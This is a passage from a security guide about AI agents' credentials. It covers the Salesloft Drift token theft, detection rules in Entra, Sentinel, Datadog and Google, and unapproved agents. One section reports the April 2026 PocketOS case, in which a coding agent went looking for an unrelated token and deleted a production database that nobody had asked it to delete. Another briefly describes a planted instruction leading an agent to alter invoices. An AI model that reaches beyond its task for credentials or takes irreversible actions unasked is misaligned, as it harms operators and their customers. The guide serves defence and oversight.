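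Reconnecting too soon creates another risk. When Salesloft first detected the problem, it revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce and asked administrators to reauthorise Drift. About a week later, Salesforce disabled Drift entirely, and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September. Customers who followed Salesloft's first advice gave Drift new tokens before investigators had established that its systems were safe. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no continuing malicious activity, but it had not yet found the root cause.

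Cutting off a supplier also interrupts work. When Salesforce disabled all Salesloft connections, customers could still use Salesloft, but its activity records and updates no longer reached Salesforce. Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of data before restarting the connection. Salesforce restored the Salesloft connections on 7 September but left Drift disabled "until further notice", according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Salesforce still had not restored Drift when IT Brew reported on the aftermath in February 2026.

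### What to record about a supplier's token

A credential map should include every token that a supplier holds, even though the company can't see the supplier's copy. The entry should list the token's scopes and, separately, the data it can reach, including any keys that customers have pasted into support cases. Cloudflare's report on the theft doesn't list the scopes of its Drift token, but the intruders used it to query accounts, contacts and user records as well as cases. A website chat agent may need to create a contact or a support case, but it is harder to see why it would need to export the text of every past case. Cloudflare now recommends that companies audit every outside application for least privilege.

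The entry also needs an owner, who receives the supplier's notices and can decide whether to disconnect the integration. Salesloft posted a notice when it revoked the Salesforce connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't know its own data was involved until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August. An owner who followed up the broken connection might have started the investigation three days earlier. That was too late to stop the export, which finished on 17 August, but customers could have replaced their exposed credentials sooner.

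A date of last use helps to find tokens that nobody needs, but Zscaler's experience shows that it isn't enough. Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that it had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The intruders used it in the meantime. Their calls would have made the token look still in use, so the map should also record when the company stopped needing it, so that any later call is treated as suspicious. BeyondMachines' *SpyCloud confirms data exposure in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* reports that SpyCloud, another security company, was a former Drift customer when it disclosed that the theft may have exposed its data.

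Finally, the entry should list the steps for revoking the supplier's access, to save time in the next incident. Cloudflare had to disable the Drift user account, revoke the application's client ID and secrets, and remove Salesloft's software and browser extensions. It also disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce and now replaces their secrets weekly.

None of these fields shows how well the supplier protects its copy. Curry said Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, but he didn't know how it stored customers' tokens or how the intruders had extracted them.

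### What the customers' logs could show

The clearest sign of the intrusion was the network address. Salesloft told customers to treat any successful connection from outside Drift's published addresses as suspect. The intruders connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Some of their programs also sent unusual names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", but these names are weaker evidence because a program can be set to send any name.

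The calls were also strange for a chat agent, which has no obvious reason to look up API limits or delete an export job.

A detection rule based on IP addresses would have given Cloudflare far more time to respond than one based on export size. The address rule could have raised an alert at the login on 12 August, about four and a half days before the export began, while the size rule could have raised one only during the 202-second export or afterwards. Salesforce did warn Zscaler about calls from unauthorised IP addresses, but only a week after the theft had ended.

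These signals help only if the company keeps the relevant logs. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, advised customers to examine Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs "if enabled". Larsen and colleagues found that deleting the export jobs hadn't affected the logs, and Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from what remained. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it had worked with Salesforce to provide more detailed records for its cloud monitoring product. These records link activity to a particular connected application and include more information about its permissions, which makes unusual behavior by an integration easier to notice.

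### Ordinary token theft

The thefts are not evidence that AI models misuse their access, although CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked them to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. None of the published investigations found that Drift's model chose a harmful action or followed a planted instruction. The intruders took Drift's tokens and called Salesforce with their own programs, and Bradbury suspects that a single script did most of the work. A calendar application with the same tokens would have exposed the same records.

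The theft shows that safeguards on a model's behaviour can't protect credentials stored outside the model. On 25 August, Salesforce announced that Agentforce, its AI agent product, would ask users to confirm more actions, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Such confirmations would not stop someone who has stolen the agent's token and calls Salesforce directly.

Suppliers of agents also hold many customers' credentials in one place, and an agent usually becomes more useful as customers connect it to more systems. Other suppliers with many connections carry the same risk. In June 2026, intruders entered the systems of Klue, a market intelligence service, using an old API credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never removed. They added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*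 (2026), customers had used those tokens to connect Klue to services including Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack. Even if customers had listed every token they had given Klue, only Klue could have found and cancelled the prototype credential.

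## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

An AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the live production database that the company's customers depend on. The agent used a token it had found in a file on a machine where it was already working, whereas the Drift intruders had to break into a supplier to get their tokens.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day, 25 April 2026, in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the post, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes, when it found mismatched credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual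 disk on which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, stores a database's files. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and deleted the volume with a single call to Railway. The volume held the production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

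### Where the accounts differ

Railway replied on 28 April with a blog post by one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms Crane's account of the call and the token, but differs on two points that affect what others can learn from the case.

| | Crane, 25 April | Abdelwahab, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the token | Adding and removing web domains | Not stated |
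| What it allowed | Everything; Railway offered no narrower token | Everything in the account; narrower tokens existed |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps copies offsite |
| Recovery | No answer from Railway after more than 30 hours | Railway has recovered all the data |

Crane later confirmed the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News that Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, making contact with Crane. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for more than a day. Tom's Hardware says the parties were working together on improvements almost as soon as the data was back. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says whether Railway used PocketOS's own backups or the offsite copies.

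ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no reply from either. The account of what the agent did before the call therefore relies on Crane's word. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the agent only as having "reportedly" deleted the data.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates these explanations from patterns in its training and the conversation in front of it, and that agents can be sycophantic. The "confession" is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted.

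One of the agent's quoted instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule didn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Better wording might have helped, but the rule was only text for the model to read and couldn't block an action. Crane also wants the systems that receive the agent's calls to enforce the limits.

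### Five failures and their controls

**The agent could read the token.** Railway says the token was long-lived and stored on a developer's machine. Coding agents usually run with the developer's file access, so they can read any key the developer has saved. PocketOS could have kept the token in a secrets store that released it only to the program that managed domains. A secret scan of the machine would also have found the token, and the credential map would then have shown that the agent could indirectly reach production.

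Railway also offers a connection for AI tools. According to Abdelwahab, the user signs in with a browser and picks the projects the agent may use, and no token is left on disk. He adds that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the connection limits only the agents that use it. An agent that finds an old token in a file can bypass it, as the PocketOS agent did.

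PocketOS had created the token for domain work and nobody had assigned it to this task, so it became an unmapped credential when the agent picked it up. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and ran the call, as it would have for an automated deployment script. An IP address restriction like the one that protected Okta from the Drift intruders would probably not have helped, because the agent was calling from a machine the company used.

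A control on PocketOS's side would have had a better chance of preventing the deletion. If the agent's outgoing calls had passed through a gateway that accepted only the credentials on the agent's list, the gateway would have rejected this token regardless of its permissions.

The token allowed far more than domain changes. Crane writes that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete volumes, and that Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning. Abdelwahab concedes that the page didn't make the choice of token obvious and that the easiest route produced one with too much access. PocketOS had an account token, which works across everything the customer has. Abdelwahab also lists workspace tokens, which work in one workspace, and project tokens, which work in one project or even one environment within it.

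A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion. However, PocketOS wanted the token to manage its domains, and public domains normally point to a live service, so the token may well have had to work in production. All three kinds of token limit where the token works. Abdelwahab describes no token that can change a domain but can't delete a disk. OAuth scopes come closest, but Railway built OAuth for outside applications. In the map's terms, customers could narrow the resource but not the operation. Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all, but right to ask for tokens limited by operation, which would have stopped this call.

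**The deletion needed no confirmation.** Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is the weakest of these, since an agent that can write an API call can also fill in a name. Approval by text message is harder to bypass. Email works only if the agent can't access the mailbox.

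Requiring confirmation causes problems for deployment scripts, which depend on calls that run without anyone present. Delaying the deletion avoids this, because the script receives a response and continues while the data stays recoverable until the deletion takes effect.

**Deleting the data also deleted the backups.** Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups help when a faulty update corrupts some records, but not when the whole volume is deleted. The control is a copy in another account or with another company, under a credential that the agent can't reach. A nightly copy stored this way would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of data, even without Railway's help.

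PocketOS recovered its data because Railway had copies that PocketOS couldn't see or control. Other customers could hardly have counted on a similar recovery. When a user reported a similar loss on Railway's forum eleven days earlier, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't offer a restore in that thread.

### Alerting and refusing when harm takes seconds

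A detection rule raises an alert, and then a person has to act on it. It can prevent harm only if

t(log) + t(rule) + t(person) < t(harm)

Here t(log) is the time until the log entry arrives, t(rule) is the wait until the rule next runs, and t(person) is how long someone takes to respond. The right-hand side, t(harm), is the time between the first suspicious event and irreversible damage. It was more than four days for Cloudflare in the Drift theft and at most nine seconds for PocketOS. Even if PocketOS's log entries had arrived instantly, the wait for a rule that ran every five minutes would have averaged 150 seconds, nearly 17 times as long as the whole incident.

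Running the rule more often wouldn't have solved the problem. The deletion is the only call that Crane describes the agent making with the token, so Railway's logs would first have shown an unmapped credential in use when they recorded the deletion. Any earlier sign was on the developer's machine, where the agent searched files and opened the one with the token. Monitoring software there could have detected this, but it would have had to stop the agent without waiting for anyone to read an alert.

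The receiving service, or a gateway in front of the agent, has to refuse a call before it takes effect. To do that, it needs a condition that a program can test on the spot. Railway could not test whether a domain token was being used for domain work, because the token did not record its purpose. If PocketOS had registered the token for its domains, but the register did not name who could use it, refusing unregistered tokens would not have been enough either.

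A false refusal can make a night's deployment fail, whereas a false alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. Refusal therefore makes sense only where the harm would be fast and permanent, such as when a caller tries to delete a volume or send a payment with a credential that the map doesn't assign to it. Using an unmapped credential to read a list of domains can raise an alert instead.

A delay makes t(harm) longer. With 48 hours to undo a deletion, even an alert that someone reads the next morning comes in time. According to the employee on the forum, Railway's dashboard already worked this way, queuing the deletion and emailing the customer a link to restore the volume. Without the delay, an alert would have helped PocketOS very little, since Crane had noticed the loss and publicly contacted Railway within ten minutes.

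### A reckless agent or a dangerous token

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been given a token with full permissions. The description "rogue" has support. When the agent ran into a credential problem in staging, instead of stopping to ask, it searched for another credential and took a permanent step that nobody had requested. But saying it had been given the token is misleading, since in both Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts the agent found the token by itself.

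The other reading is that Railway's design would have hurt anyone who was careless. The best evidence for it is the forum report from eleven days earlier, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), which describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. Using the same API call, the user deleted the wrong one, which contained the company's production data. The post doesn't mention an agent.

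Some customers blamed PocketOS. The user sungkhum started the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* after reading Crane's post. One reply says that anyone who doesn't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine. Another calls the scope of Railway's command-line tokens "pretty dangerous". Both have a point, but customers can only judge how carefully to store a token if they know what it can do.

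Unlike antjanlaban, who meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one, the PocketOS agent wasn't supposed to delete anything and used a token meant for something else. A 48-hour delay would have saved both databases, while a more cautious agent would have saved only PocketOS's, which is a good argument for fixing the platform first.

The agent's behaviour still matters. An agent that looks for other credentials when it is blocked makes every forgotten token within its reach a risk, and if the first token it finds lacks the permissions it needs, it may look for another. Abdelwahab argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. He gives no figures, and one incident can't show how often agents use more access than a task needs, so experiments are needed to measure that.

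### What Railway changed

Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API and also delays deleting the backups. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, Railway said it made the change after seeing the agent delete the database. Abdelwahab promised to review the page where customers create tokens, but the changelog lists no new type of token limited to specific operations.

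Cooper also pointed to Guardrails, a product that lets administrators switch off certain actions for other members of a workspace. When Abdelwahab described it, its two policies restricted public web domains and public network connections to a service, and neither covered deletion.

If another agent found the same kind of token today, it could still delete the volume, but the owner would have two days to notice and reverse the deletion. That is a large improvement for this particular accident. However, the delay doesn't protect against data being copied, which was the harm in the Drift thefts, and an account token still gives access to everything in the account.

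The PocketOS incident also shows that a staging environment may not confine an agent, since an agent working in one could delete production data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had entered outside organisations' systems. Anyone who runs an agent in a test environment should first check which networks and credentials it can reach from there.

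## Rules that watch agents' credentials: Microsoft, Datadog and Google

PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a token that nobody had assigned to it. A detection rule can flag such an action only if a log shows which agent acted and which credential it used. Many logs show a person's name or a shared account instead of the agent, so a company often has to give its agents separate identities before it can write useful rules.

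### An identity for each agent

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own accounts, called agent identities, separate from those of people and ordinary programs. To sign in, the agent's software first authenticates as the blueprint, the template behind the agent identity, and then exchanges the result for a token in the agent identity's name. As Graeber explains, only the blueprint authenticates with a supplied credential. A credential map should therefore record the secret or certificate under the blueprint, along with every agent identity the blueprint can sign in as.

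Each agent identity and each blueprint must have at least one sponsor, which can be a person or a group. According to Microsoft, the sponsor has business responsibility for the agent, decides when the company no longer needs it, and can authorise its suspension during an incident. An owner handles technical operations, such as changing how the agent authenticates. Microsoft makes owners optional, so an alert may concern an agent whose only named contact is, for example, a finance manager who has never used Entra's administration page. A company that plans to act on alerts should also require an owner.

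Sponsors also help with attribution. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) restricts which kinds of group can be sponsors, so that queries can quickly and reliably identify who is responsible for an agent.

Conditional Access is the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token. Entra allows every agent's token request unless an administrator has written a policy against it. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* explains how to choose the agents a policy covers: individually, by blueprint, or by a label such as "approved by finance". For agent identities, the policy can only block access, and the only condition it can test is the agent's risk level. An administrator therefore can't restrict an agent identity to certain network addresses with such a policy, the kind of limit that protected Okta in the Drift thefts. Network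 conditions are available only for agents' user accounts, on machines that run Microsoft's network client.

These policies apply when an agent uses its own identity, but not when it acts on behalf of a user. A policy that blocked the invoice agent's identity would not block its delegated access to the employee's mailbox. According to an article on Microsoft Tech Community, the policies also don't apply when a blueprint acquires a token to create new identities.

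Entra Agent ID became generally available in May 2026, but Microsoft's documentation still marks policies for agents' user accounts, the agent-risk condition and the risk detections as previews. Gerke reports in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* that a feature to create, adjust and remove agent identities automatically is also in public preview.

Licences are another obstacle. Every Entra customer can create agent identities, but access policies for agents now require either Microsoft 365 E7 or an Agent 365 licence on top of an existing Entra or Microsoft 365 plan, according to Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* extends the requirement to risk detection. A company without these licences can still identify its agents in the logs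 but has to write its own detection rules.

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that it would automatically assign Entra identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, when a customer connects those platforms to Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. It expects to finish the rollout in December. Customers have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, but that figure doesn't show how many have an owner or an accurate list of credentials.

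### Working out which agent acted

When several programs share a service account, querying the account's log cannot reveal which of them acted. The problem appears to be common. *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of organisations could not distinguish agents' activity from people's.

A separate identity fixes most of this, but not all. In another of his May 2026 tests, Graeber had an agent called Agent001 add a client secret to a blueprint that it didn't belong to. Entra's audit log recorded the agent's name and account ID, but the field for the type of caller contained "notAgentic" and the field for its blueprint was empty. Microsoft tells customers to find agents by looking for any value other than "notAgentic" in the caller type field, so a rule written that way would have missed this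 event.

Graeber suggests that Microsoft may not yet have finished the feature, since Entra Agent ID was in preview when he tested it. A company can check its own audit log by having a test agent make a harmless change. He reconstructed the full story from four records:

| Record | What it adds | How he linked it to the record above |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The new secret and the name Agent001 | Starting point |
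| API activity log | The network address and the permission used | Agent's ID and approximate time |
| Agent's sign-in | Confirmation that Agent001 is an agent, and the ID of its blueprint | An exact match on the sign-in's identifier |
| Blueprint's sign-in | The ID of the secret that started the session | The blueprint's ID and the time |

Only one of the three links is an exact match. If Agent001 had made five changes in the same minute, an analyst could easily have paired the audit record with the wrong API call. Graeber warns that this kind of inference can always be wrong, and an automated rule that joins the same logs is no more reliable.

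Older rules can also miss agents that Entra labels correctly. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts don't recognise the new values for agents. Agjents' sign-ins are also spread across Entra's four sign-in logs, so a rule that reads only one log misses some agents.

### Five published rules

Marcel_Graewer (2026), in *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel*, gives two complete queries for watching agents' credentials in Sentinel, Microsoft's product for collecting and searching security logs. They come from a community forum post, so they aren't official Microsoft rules. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, documents a rule in *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors for agents that run on Google's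 platform. Microsoft also offers a query for Copilot Studio.

| Rule | Where it looks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded credential (Microsoft) | Definitions of Copilot Studio agents | A topic or action contains a credential in plain text |
| Credential search (Google Cloud) | Processes in the agent's container | A command searches for private keys, passwords or similar credentials |
| New credential (Marcel_Graewer) | Sentinel's `AuditLogs` table | The new value of `KeyDescription` contains a key that the old value lacked |
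| New address (Marcel_Graewer) | Sentinel's `AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs` table | A successful sign-in comes from an `IPAddress` that the application hadn't used in the previous 14 days |
| Client secret (Datadog) | Entra's service principal sign-in log | `clientCredentialType` is `clientSecret` |

The table is ordered by stage, from a key left in an agent's settings to a credential being used to sign in. Earlier alerts give the company more time to respond but are weaker evidence that anything has gone wrong.

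### Before anyone uses the credential

In Copilot Studio, a topic is a scripted part of a conversation and an action is a step the agent can carry out. Builders sometimes paste an API key into either one while testing and leave it there when they publish. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can then copy the key. Microsoft's security product, Defender, has a query for such keys, "Hardcoded Credentials in Topics or Actions", in the AI Agent folder of its community queries.

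The query finds stored keys, whether or not anyone has misused them. Each confirmed result goes in the credential map as a Contains entry. Such a search can flag a sample key copied from documentation or a key that expired last year, and it can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Microsoft recommends keeping the key in its secrets store, Azure Key Vault, and having the agent fetch it when it runs. The company should also cancel the old key, since the query can't show who has already copied it.

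Of the three companies' rules, Google's detects activity closest to the moment when the PocketOS agent started looking for a token. Agents on Google's platform run in containers, which are isolated packages of software and files. A watcher process records what happens inside the container, and the service reports a finding if a command searches for Google Cloud credentials, private keys or passwords. The alert can arrive before the agent uses any credentials it finds.

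The detector works only for agents deployed to Google's Agent Runtime, so it wouldn't have covered the PocketOS agent, which was running in a coding tool. It would probably also raise false alarms about an agent whose job is to find exposed secrets in code. Google's watcher can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss the beginning of a task. The service also keeps no record of events it classifies as harmless, so an investigator can't search them later for something it missed. All of these detectors were still in preview.

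A related Google detector reports when an agent fetches a service account token from the metadata server, which gives programs in the cloud their credentials. Google rates this finding low severity by default, which makes sense because a program may need such a token for ordinary work, and the fetch alone doesn't show what the agent did with it.

Marcel_Graewer's rule looks for new credentials on applications in Entra. An intruder who adds a secret to an application can keep using its permissions even after the company resets every employee's password. The query compares the application's list of keys before and after each successful change. If a key was added, it reports the key, the application and whoever made the change.

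Graeber's test event appears to meet all of these conditions. The old list contained "My Blueprint Secret" and the new list contained both that secret and "New Blueprint Secret", so the subtraction leaves one key. The alert would show Agent001 as the initiator but no network address, because the audit record for this change doesn't contain one.

The rule keeps only changes whose target has the type "Application". According to Microsoft, Entra logs changes to a blueprint as application events, but changes to an agent identity as service principal events. The rule may therefore miss a credential that someone adds directly to a service principal, although Marcel_Graewer intended to include such changes. Adding a test credential to each kind of account would show whether it does.

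Routine replacement of credentials is the main source of false alarms. Removing an old key doesn't trigger the rule, but adding its replacement does. If a company replaced the secrets of 40 applications every week, as Cloudflare now does for its Salesforce connections, it would get about 40 harmless alerts a week. Marcel_Graewer recommends excluding the accounts that normally make these changes from the search but keeping every application in it. An intruder who took over an excluded deployment account could then add a secret without triggering an alert, so that account needs especially close protection.

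The security software company Elastic has a similar rule, *Entra ID Service Principal Credentials Created by Unusual User* (Songer, 2021), which alerts only when an unusual user adds a service principal credential. Songer notes that most organisations rarely add such credentials. This is less likely to be true where many agents have secrets that expire every few weeks.

### When the credential is in use

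Marcel_Graewer's address rule lists the IP addresses each application used during the previous 14 days and reports any successful sign-in in the past day from an address not on the list. The rule suits programs on servers, which usually sign in from the same few addresses, better than employees, who may connect from home, a hotel and a phone in one day. A similar rule could have flagged many of the Drift intruders' calls.

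The 14-day window suits agents that work every day. An agent that runs only at the end of each month, to close the financial accounts, has no addresses in that window, so it would look new each time. An agent whose cloud provider keeps changing its address also causes repeated alerts. Marcel_Graewer suggests comparing the network operator instead of the exact address, but an intruder who rented a server from the same operator would then look familiar.

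This rule also adds an address to its list of known addresses once a sign-in from it is more than a day old, and later sign-ins from that address raise no alert. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert on Monday may therefore not get another on Wednesday. It would be safer to add an address only after someone has confirmed it.

Neither Sentinel query filters for agents, so both cover every application in the logs they read. Marcel_Graewer wrote them mainly for "classic" agents, which run on ordinary application accounts and fall outside Entra's agent protections. These include a company's own scripts and the Copilot Studio agents it built before enabling Agent ID. He argues that the company's own log searches are the only detection available for these agents until it moves them to Agent ID.

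Datadog's rule checks how an agent proves its identity. Agents hosted in Foundry should sign in with a certificate or a federated credential (a signed statement from another system that Entra trusts). Neither uses a client secret, which is like a password and can be pasted into a file. A sign-in with a client secret therefore suggests that someone has added one or that a builder misconfigured the agent.

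A developer who tests an agent with a secret would trigger the same alert. Datadog advises analysts to check whether the agent is a known deployment, whether it normally uses the resource, and whether the address and country make sense. If the agent is compromised, they should replace or remove the secret. Even if the activity is harmless, the company has found a long-lived secret that it can replace with a safer credential.

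This rule could miss a client secret if it checks only agent identities. In Graeber's records, Agent001 signed in with a federated credential, as Datadog expects, but its blueprint had signed in with a client secret about half a second earlier, and the whole session depended on that secret. The rule should therefore check blueprints too. Companies that still use secrets for testing could exclude the blueprints reserved for that purpose.

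Entra also has its own risk detection. According to Microsoft, it learns each agent's normal activity and flags changes such as a surge in sign-ins or access to a resource the agent doesn't usually use. All of these detections are "offline", meaning Entra makes them after the event instead of during the sign-in. Entra keeps issuing tokens to an agent it has marked as high risk unless an administrator has created a policy to block risky agents.

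### The unmapped-credential rule

Each of these rules checks for an indirect sign that an unauthorized person or agent is using a credential. A company with a credential map can check directly whether it assigned the credential to the agent using it.

```
for each successful sign-in or API call in the logs:
    agent = the agent that made the call
    credential = the ID or fingerprint of the credential it used

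    if agent or credential is unknown:
        put the event on a list for investigation
    else if (agent, credential) is not in Holds:
        raise an alert
```

Suppose the invoice agent still has access to the archive that contains the database administrator's key. The rule reads these two log lines:

| Time | Agent | Credential | Action | Pair in the map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Invoice agent | Storage key | Read a scanned invoice | Yes |
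| 09:14:31 | Invoice agent | Database administrator's key | Read the customer table | No |

The first line passes. The second raises an alert, even though the key is valid and the database accepted it. The map may well list this key under the administrator, so the rule has to look up the pair. A rule that only checked whether the key was in the map would then let the second line through.

The example assumes that somebody has filled in the agent column. A real database would probably record only the administrator's account and a network address. That address identifies the invoice agent only if no other program runs on its server. Otherwise, the company needs another way to identify the agent, such as a gateway that records which program sent each call.

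When no log identifies the agent, the company can still check whether a credential is being used from the expected server. Kale gives a query for this on AWS. It takes one access key and the address of the server that should hold it, then lists every recorded call from any other address over the past seven days. The results may include another internal service that shares the key, which is a smaller problem but should still be recorded in the credential map. The query wouldn't detect the invoice agent if it used the key from the permitted server.

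A rule that compared short-lived tokens would alert every time Entra issued a new one, so the map should store the longer-lived credential or consent behind each token. In Entra's logs, a blueprint's sign-in includes the ID of the secret it used, and an agent's sign-in includes the ID of its federated credential. Graeber recommends searching later sign-ins for the ID of the newly added secret, which is the same test applied to one credential.

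The map must not approve new credentials automatically. If a program copied every new secret from Entra's audit log into Holds, it would also copy any secret an intruder had added, and the rule would treat that secret as legitimate. Newly discovered credentials should stay on a separate list until the agent's owner confirms them.

### How many alerts would be false

Even a very accurate map can produce too many alerts. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real company. Suppose its agents and other programs sign in two million times a day, and 0.01% of those sign-ins use a legitimate credential that nobody has added to the map yet. The rule then raises

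2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200 false alerts a day

or 1,400 a week. If there is also one real case a week and the rule catches it, only 1 alert in 1,401 is real.

Many of these alerts have an ordinary explanation. For example, an engineer may have replaced a key on Tuesday, before the map's scheduled update that night. The company can compare each alert with its change records and close those that match an approved change. If this closes 95% of the false alerts, 70 remain each week.

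| | Without change records | With change records |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a week | 1,400 | 70 |
| All alerts a week | 1,401 | 71 |
| Share that are real | 1 in 1,401 | 1 in 71 |
| Work at 10 minutes per alert | About 234 hours | About 12 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the alerts would occupy nearly six full-time analysts without the matching, but less than a third of one analyst's time with it. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

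r / (r + N × f × (1 − e))

where r is the number of real cases a week, N is the number of sign-ins a week, f is the fraction that involve unrecorded but legitimate changes, and e is the fraction of those that the change records explain. To make one alert in ten real, the company would have to explain about 99.4% of the false ones.

The result also depends heavily on how often real cases happen, which a company rarely knows. If there were only one a year, the matching would still leave 3,640 false alerts for each real one. Analysts would reasonably expect the next alert to be harmless and might eventually stop reading alerts carefully. Kale describes the same problem with a rule that reports large requests. If a data agent legitimately sends such requests every day, the security team learns to ignore the alert.

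A change record should count as a match only if it names both the agent and the credential, and if someone other than the requester approved it. With a looser match, a secret that an intruder added to the invoice agent could be mistaken for part of an engineer's approved work that same afternoon, and the case could be closed.

Grouping sign-ins by agent and key also reduces the number of alerts. If a new key signs in 20 times before anyone records it, the analyst needs only one alert. In the example, this would cut 200 false alerts a day to 10 before any matching. The alert should still include the later sign-ins, because they show what the agent did with the key.

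### What these rules miss

An agent can do serious harm with a credential that the map correctly assigns to it. If a planted instruction leads the invoice agent to change an amount using its usual password, the pair of agent and password is in Holds, so the rule raises no alert. The rule would also have missed the Drift thefts if a customer had mapped the stolen token to Drift and treated every call with it as Drift's. Detecting such misuse requires a separate check on what the agent does.

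Kale proposes comparing each agent with its own activity over 30 days, including the services it contacts, its working hours and the size of its requests. This could detect an invoice agent that suddenly opened the payroll system, but it would be much less likely to detect one altered invoice among hundreds of normal changes in the accounting system.

Missing logs are harder to notice because they produce no alerts. According to Marcel_Graewer, Entra doesn't send service principal sign-ins to Sentinel unless an administrator turns that on, and many teams write their rules without checking. If it's off, their address rule searches an empty table every day. A simple second rule should raise an alert if an expected log has received no records for, say, an hour.

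Some calls never reach Entra. An agent that uses an accounting application's own API key appears only in that application's log, if the application keeps one. Users may also reach an agent without signing in through Entra. Microsoft has a check that searches 30 days of sign-ins for evidence that users authenticate before using an agent. If it finds none, the agent's owner has to inspect the settings of the system that hosts the agent. Kale's AWS query likewise misses reads of single files unless the company has turned on file-access logging.

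Even a correct rule can fire too late to prevent an attack if the logs are delayed. In Graeber's test, according to the log's timestamps, the agent's sign-in record became available 107 seconds after the sign-in, and the blueprint's record 136 seconds after. The agent sent the request to add the new secret 19 seconds before the blueprint's record was ready. An alert after two or three minutes would still help an investigator cancel that secret before it was used much.

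Marcel_Graewer's address rule may be much slower, since it covers one day at a time. A company that ran it once a day could receive an alert almost 24 hours after the sign-in. Running it every ten minutes would shorten the wait, provided the system didn't send repeated results again.

### No published detection rates

None of the publishers of these five rules gives a measured detection or false-alarm rate. Graeber's test provides real log records, but it covers one event and doesn't show how often a rule would catch similar events in a busy company. Kale cites survey figures on the problem, including that 58% of organisations take five hours or more to discover an incident involving an agent, but these figures don't measure how well any of the rules work.

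A company can measure part of this itself. On random days, the security team could give a test agent a harmless credential that the map assigns to a different agent, have it sign in, and record whether an alert arrives and how long it takes. If the rule catches all 30 independent tests, the true miss rate for that kind of event is probably below 10%, because a rule that missed one in ten would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The tests should cover each important system separately, since catching every test in Entra doesn't show whether the company would detect a misused API key in the accounting application.

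## Finding agents that nobody approved: Elastic and Okta

A company can check an agent's credentials against its credential map only if it knows the agent exists. An unapproved agent is missing from the register, which lists an owner and a purpose for each approved agent. It may do useful work, but nobody has reviewed what it can access and nobody is responsible for switching it off.

### How agents appear without approval

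Many business products now include a tool for building agents. A sales manager with a licence for Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce can build one in an afternoon, and the security team sees no purchase request because the company already pays for the product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes agents that start as a plugin, a no-code workflow, or a feature someone switched on in an existing application.

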